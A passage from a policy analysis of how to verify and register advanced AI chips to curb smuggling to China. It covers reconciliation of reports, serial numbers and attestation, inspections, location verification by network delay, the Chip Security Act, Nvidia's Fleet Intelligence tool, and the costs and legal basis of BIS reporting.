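Other evidence comes from individual cases. The New York Times found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips sent to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the proposal for cloud companies to report their customers' computing, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A shell company in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and then disappears.

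The checks below run from weakest to strongest, but only roughly, because a surprise visit can reveal more about a single building than any remote measurement.

### Matching the two sides of a sale

The easiest check is to compare the seller's report with the buyer's. Suppose the server maker in the earlier example reports selling 20,000 chips to the cloud company in Texas, which reports buying only 18,000. Officials could then ask both companies about the other 2,000. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a shipment still in transit when the quarter ended, so officials would need delivery dates before accusing anyone.

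If officials match buyers' reports against suppliers' reports, a buyer can't hide chips by under-reporting as long as its supplier reports honestly. Matching is much less useful against a shell company that sends chips on to China, because the company did buy the chips and will confirm the purchase. Officials might notice when it stops filing, but by then the chips are already there. Matching also can't detect a sale that neither side reports.

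Governments could match their records in the same way. Malaysia, for example, has asked the United States for a list of buyers, which it could compare with its own import declarations.

### Serial numbers

Serial numbers let regulators compare reports chip by chip instead of only comparing totals. If two data centres claim the same chip, at least one of them is wrong. If police find a smuggled server, they can trace it to the last company that reported owning it, and that company has to explain what happened next. After a few such cases, resellers would have more reason to be careful about their customers.

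Officials learn nothing from a serial number until somebody sees the chip, and a smuggler can change a label or copy a valid number onto false paperwork. Recent Nvidia chips can be identified more reliably because each holds a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign a message. This process, called attestation, proves that the message came from that chip and not from one with a copied label.

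### Physical inspection

An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, but doesn't need to examine all of them. Suppose an operator reports 20,000 chips and has secretly sold 2,000. The inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 30 are still there is:

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

The inspector therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the operator had sold only 200 of the chips, the inspector would need to ask for about 300 to have a similar chance. The inspector has to choose which chips to check, because the operator would pick only chips it still had.

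Surprise matters too. An operator with a week's notice could borrow chips from another site, so inspectors may need to visit both sites on the same day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill because it lists "periodic" audits and doesn't require random or short-notice ones. (Rehman writes as a layperson who read the March 2026 text, but the objection is a sensible one.)

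Inspectors also need access to the buyer's site. Nvidia already checks some customers' sites after delivery, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had blocked some of these inspections. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A seller can punish a refusal this way, but it loses a customer when it does. Government inspectors wouldn't have that conflict of interest, though BIS has few of them.

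### Rewards for informants

Smuggling thousands of chips takes warehouse workers, drivers, freight agents and technicians, and a reward would give any of them a reason to tell the authorities. The US securities regulator, for example, pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. On the same terms, a $50 million penalty for chip smuggling would earn an informant between $5 million and $15 million.

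Informants can reveal things that no record contains, such as an unregistered data centre or an agreement between a buyer and a seller to file matching false reports. They could also expose an undeclared training run in the United States, since many engineers would have to work on it.

Informants have less incentive to come forward if their reward depends on collecting a penalty and the guilty company is a shell with no assets. The government would then need a separate fund to pay them. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so tips are best used to decide where to send inspectors.

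### How delay-based location verification works

Location verification uses technical means to confirm that a chip is in or near the place its owner reports. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals don't reach into data centres and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature, so it knows which chip replied, and records the time the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

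maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away.

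Suppose a company reports that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the landmark server in Singapore. Sanya, on China's southern coast, is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Round trip from Singapore | Maximum distance | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur and isn't in Sanya |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It isn't in Sanya, but could be in Indonesia |
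| 25 ms | 2,500 km | It could be in southern China, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection |
| No reply | No limit | It could be broken, in storage, disconnected or smuggled |

With several servers, officials can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. They should make the circles large enough to allow for faster links. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so if a 10-millisecond round trip is made partly by radio, the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which would still exclude Sanya.

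### What location checks miss

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but often not enough to tell nearby data centres apart. An owner could move chips to an undeclared building across town without changing the result much.

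Location checks don't show who is using a chip either. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where their owner reported them, which is why BIS wrote separate rules on remote access. An American developer could also train an undeclared model on chips that all pass their location checks. The checks would only help an auditor confirm that the chips on the developer's list are still in the area it reported.

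The same Voltgrid News article cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. For example, a smuggler could extract a chip's secret key and install it in a computer in Malaysia, which could then respond in place of the chip in China. This would be difficult, and the smuggler would have to repeat it for every chip unless they all had the same flaw.

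Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers rented from Google's cloud service, according to Transformer. The demonstration shows that existing chips can sign and return a timed message, but it is weaker evidence of how the method would perform against a smuggler trying to defeat it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimates that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Rented cloud servers might cost less.

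### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a matching bill in the House. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year, up from 180 days in the 2025 version, to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chips.

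The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site audits, company statements and replies to timed messages, rather than requiring location signals. The choice would matter because a shell company could sign a false statement far more easily than it could fake a fast reply from a missing chip. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

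The bill has support from both parties. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren also backs the bill. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification, but by mid-November 2026 the administration had not endorsed the bill.

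The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposes the tracking requirements and in March 2026 called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" during private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

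Opponents have a stronger argument that tracking could drive away foreign customers. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that strict American export rules for satellites after 1998, which he had voted for, led foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. He fears that buyers will similarly turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But those sales grew under the existing limits on American exports, so they are weak evidence of how buyers outside China would react to tracking. Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and some foreign customers may share the worry, but delay-based checks don't need a remote off switch or access to the customer's data.

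The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed to enter the final version, people familiar with the talks told Eastland. They expected the final text within days and said the chip measures had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century.

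Like the monthly export reports, the act could help an auditor check a developer's overseas sites but not its American ones.

### Fleet Intelligence and Nvidia's new rules

Nvidia already has software that could meet some of the act's requirements. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is a free tool that data centre operators install on their servers to monitor their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess where chips are. It works with Nvidia's three latest generations of chips, but only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support its attestation feature, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool therefore offers weaker proof of identity for the H100 and H200, which belong to the oldest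 of the three generations.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also said it would continue its site checks after delivery and apply the new US remote-access rules worldwide.

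The announcement gave no start date and didn't list the chip models covered, which customers and regulators would need to know. Nvidia also didn't disclose any penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Refusing to sell them more chips would be an obvious penalty, but it wouldn't recover those already delivered.

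Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and nobody outside the company has checked this figure. xAI had about that many chips at its Memphis site alone in July 2024.

A more basic limit is that the operator has to install and run the tool, which a smuggler wouldn't do. The technology site TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that Fleet Intelligence "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". TechCrunch also said the tool doesn't send data directly to Nvidia, while TecnoAndroid says the data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. If Nvidia can't see the data, it can't notice when a chip stops responding, and officials will have to get the information from the customer.

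The tool would be more useful alongside a registry. Suppose a neocloud's registry entries show 20,000 chips, but only 19,400 reply. Most of the other 600 may be broken or in boxes, but an inspector could ask to see them by serial number. Without the registry, the operator could install the software on 19,400 chips and declare that it had no others.

Some resellers seem willing to cooperate if it helps them get approval to sell. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool on those terms. He worried that the new US export rules would slow sales to honest customers.

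### What Nvidia told Congress

In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the smuggling was happening far down the supply chain, among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. If he is right, reports from chip designers alone would not reveal it.

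In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He said Fleet Intelligence could help detect smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for government and industry to share information.

Huang also told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said Nvidia had found no proof of diversion but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list in June 2025. Huang said he learned of the listing only later.

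Many lawmakers did not believe Huang. Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, and cited his past claims that Nvidia tracked every chip. Teter had testified to two House committees in closed session the day before, and lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's controls were probably those of a video game chip company.

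The senators also want to know what the government did with the information it had. They have called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, to testify on 17 December, and have authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

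## What chip reporting would cost and what could prevent it

A large company could probably fill in a chip purchase report in a few hours. Tracking the chips after their first owner sells them and employing officials who can check the reports would cost much more. A reporting requirement could fail if BIS lacks the legal power to impose it, or if companies persuade Congress that the records would expose their secrets.

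### The official estimate

In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering its questions, but it gave no dollar cost. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. If 15 companies shared the hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year. At $300 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for staff time on an audit, that would cost each company about $100,000 a year and all 15 together $1.5 million.

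The trade association CCIA replied in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. It didn't offer another estimate, but it asked BIS to collect reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and to allow 60 days for follow-up answers instead of 30. If the work took ten times as long as the official estimate, each company would pay about $1 million, as much as the fee for an AAL-2 audit.

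Neither view is much help in judging a report that covers only chips. BIS planned to ask about training, security and safety tests, which take far longer to describe than a purchase. But its estimate left out the time its officials would spend reading the answers.

In its summary of *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, the research organisation Convergence Analysis measures the burden by the number of companies involved, not in hours or dollars. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could register new chips by working with two or three American vendors. This count leaves out later buyers and companies such as Google that design chips for their own data centres.

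### How many chips and how many reports

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how many chips a reporting system would have to handle. Its data-centre revenue was about $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At $40,000 per chip, the top of the 2023 price range in the *Asterisk* essay:

$89 billion ÷ $40,000 ≈ 2.2 million chips

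At $10,000 per chip, the count would be 8.9 million. The lower count, which assumes a higher price, is probably closer because Nvidia now sells newer and faster chips and some of the revenue comes from networking equipment. If sales stayed at this level, Nvidia would sell about 8.9 million chips a year at the higher price.

The number of reports depends mostly on the trigger quantity, which is the smallest purchase a buyer has to report. If buyers report only purchases of at least T chips, the number of reports can't exceed the number of chips sold divided by T. The table assumes that each report takes two hours and costs the buyer $600.

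| Trigger quantity | Most reports possible in a year | Most that buyers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips | 1,780 | $1.1 million |
| 1,000 chips | 8,900 | $5.3 million |
| 100 chips | 89,000 | $53 million |
| 8 chips (a typical server) | 1.1 million | $670 million |

The true numbers would be lower because the biggest customers buy tens of thousands of chips at a time and many customers are outside the United States. But the table counts each chip only once, and a server maker and a cloud company may both report buying the same chip.

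The total cost would also rise if several companies had to report the same chips. The Future of Life Institute's response to BIS, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed that chipmakers report large sales, large owners report resales, and data centres report the type and number of chips they held. Three reports on every purchase of at least 1,000 chips would cost at most $16 million a year, and officials could compare the reports.

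Even if reporting began at purchases of eight chips, the paperwork would add only about 0.2 per cent to the price of the chips. Supervising so many buyers would be the harder problem.

### Following chips through resale

In the earlier example, a cloud company in Texas bought 20,000 chips and sold 6,000 of them three years later. The original purchase requires one report, which costs $600 for chips worth up to $800 million. If the 6,000 used chips eventually reach buyers who each want a single eight-chip server, a complete registry requires 750 reports from 750 owners, plus another whenever an owner moves, sells or scraps a server.

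Officials would easily notice if a large cloud company stopped reporting, but would be much less likely to notice a missing report from one of 750 small owners, some of whom might never have heard of the rule.

Tracking chips abroad would be harder still. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them to the US government. It thinks the government would have to greatly expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. It also expects allied governments to object to the surveillance.

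### Whether BIS could handle the reports

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement resources were already "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, including 25 officials stationed overseas. The administration wanted to raise these to $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

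The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $450 million for the whole agency in the 2027 financial year, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a working draft dated 12 November, would provide $414 million.

Most of the new staff would be investigators. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* counts 290 special agents, 57 analysts and 38 engineers in the request. Analysts would be more useful than agents for processing chip reports, but agents are easier to justify to Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines, while most purchase reports would bring in nothing.

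BIS's past inspections give a rough guide to how many inspectors it would need. In the 2025 financial year it made 1,840 checks on how foreign buyers were using American goods, and its overseas officers did about 88 per cent of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. If BIS had 25 such officers that year, each did about 65 checks. At that rate, visiting 1,000 chip owners once a year would take about 15 inspectors, and visiting 10,000 would take about 154. Based on the enforcement unit's budget of about $408,000 per position, the inspectors would cost about $6 million a year for 1,000 owners or $63 million for 10,000. Visits inside the United States might be quicker, though counting chips in a large data centre could take longer than an ordinary check.

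More money wouldn't immediately solve BIS's problems with planning and data. The Government Accountability Office found in *Export Controls* (2025) that 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant in 2024 and that the agency had made no comprehensive long-term staffing plan since 2016. BIS kept licence information in several classified and unclassified systems, and the other departments that review licences couldn't readily see all of it. If BIS put chip reports into another separate system, its staff might struggle to match them with export records. In its *DM FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Department of Commerce planned to modernise BIS's network with expiring money left over from other programmes instead of asking Congress for new funds.

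BIS could use the reports in its existing work. Exporters who want to sell H200 chips to China must certify that the sales won't reduce supply to American customers, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that BIS has given no method for checking this. Records of domestic purchases and delivery dates would provide some of the evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended in 2024 that BIS combine a chip registry with random inspections to catch smuggling.

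BIS also has more power over buyers in the United States than over buyers abroad. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* warns that BIS has "almost zero leverage" over chips already in China, whatever the buyer promised. American courts have jurisdiction over an American company that files a false report.

Reports would achieve little if the department didn't act on them. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, four unnamed former officials complained of such inaction. One said BIS's own officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that received Nvidia chips, and that nothing happened. Kessler points to penalties of $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million the year before. Both accounts could be true, since BIS can punish old violations while neglecting new warnings. Official records support one of the former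 officials' claims, that since 9 October 2025 BIS had added no company to the Entity List, its list of firms that need special permission to receive American goods.

### Whether existing law allows compulsory reports

BIS based its 2024 proposal on the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president require reports and records from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", if they are necessary or appropriate for administering the act. This power specifically covers information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that military suppliers would need frontier models.

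This argument is stronger for chip purchases than for much of what BIS wanted to ask about. Its ordinary industry surveys already cover production and supply chains, and asking how many chips a company has bought is similar. Asking whether a model can deceive its users is further from what these surveys usually cover.

Opponents can argue that a quarterly reporting duty with no end date is regulation rather than a study, because a study eventually ends. They can also point to the act's definition of national defence, which covers military and energy production, help for critical infrastructure, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". Chips that a company buys to run a shopping assistant fit this definition poorly. BIS could reply that the same chips could train a model with military uses. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have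 to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so BIS couldn't count on winning a close case.

BIS would have its strongest case if it asked for reports only from a few dozen companies with enough chips to train a frontier model. It would be much harder to show that national defence requires reports from everyone who owns even one server.

Export-control law is a weaker basis, because a sale from a server maker in California to a data centre in Texas isn't an export. Supporters could argue that BIS needs domestic records to trace chips that smugglers later take abroad, but the same reasoning would let BIS track almost any controlled product inside the country. Even BIS's November rule on remote access, which Wiley summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concerns activity abroad.

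A new law would remove most of this uncertainty. Convergence Analysis thought in 2024 that the president could order a registry without Congress, but that only Congress could normally provide the extra money to run it.

### Commercial secrets and stolen records

Rivals who saw a report that a developer had bought 20,000 chips would learn how fast it was expanding. CCIA welcomed BIS's promise to keep the 2024 reports confidential, but wanted the rule to exempt them explicitly from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Congress could write that exemption into a reporting law.

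Theft of the reported data is harder to rule out. A national list of chip owners and sites would help a foreign intelligence service decide where to spy. CCIA asked BIS to collect only what it needed and to use a more secure method than email. BIS could, for example, record only the state where the chips are and ask for the address before an inspection. Satellite images can already show the largest data centres, so a stolen list would mostly reveal smaller sites and who owns the chips in shared ones.

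### Foreign competition and later restrictions

Opponents of the Chip Security Act fear that tracking would drive away foreign customers, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, gives a similar warning about badly designed rules. A domestic purchase report would require nothing from foreign customers, and an American developer would be very unlikely to switch to Huawei chips to avoid a two-hour form. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make.

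The objection is stronger if the registry tracks chips overseas. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks would help American companies export more, because officials could approve sales with less fear of smuggling. The checks would have this effect only if officials did approve more sales.

A registry could also make later restrictions easier. Convergence Analysis thinks a registry wouldn't slow innovation by itself, because it doesn't forbid anything, but accepts that it would make it more feasible to limit a company's computing power. To reassure companies, Congress could list the permitted uses of the records and require a new vote before officials could use them for anything else.

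### Small owners

Omaar (2024) objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects and still miss some very capable models. A reporting threshold of 1,000 chips would spare most open-source projects, because the smallest purchase it covered would cost $10 million to $40 million. It would also spare university laboratories with a few servers and people who buy a single chip.

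A complete registry would include every buyer, and could reveal which chips a private individual owns and where they are. Resellers could instead keep the names of small buyers and hand them over only during an investigation. Officials would then take longer to notice someone collecting chips through many small purchases.

Small companies would also need help understanding the rules. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. This matters more to a reseller with ten employees than to a company with a large legal department.

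### Compared with the cost of an audit

The table compares a year of AAL-2 audits for 15 developers with a year of chip reports. It assumes that 1,000 companies file reports and that BIS employs 20 analysts to process them and 15 inspectors to visit each company once.

| | AAL-2 audits | Reports of purchases of 1,000 chips or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to companies | About $28 million, before secure facilities | At most $5.3 million |
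| Cost to government | Small if developers hire the auditors | About $14 million |
| Who pays | Developers | Chip buyers and taxpayers |
| What makes the cost grow | More developers, more models and deeper access | More owners, resales and inspections |
| Risk of delay | A month's delay could cost far more than the fee | None if companies report after delivery |

Developers pay for their own audits, so Illinois can require audits without spending much. Chip reporting would be cheaper for companies, but a government agency would need enough staff to check the reports. If Congress lowered the reporting threshold to 100 chips and the number of filers rose tenfold, BIS would need about 150 inspectors, half as many people as its enforcement unit has now.
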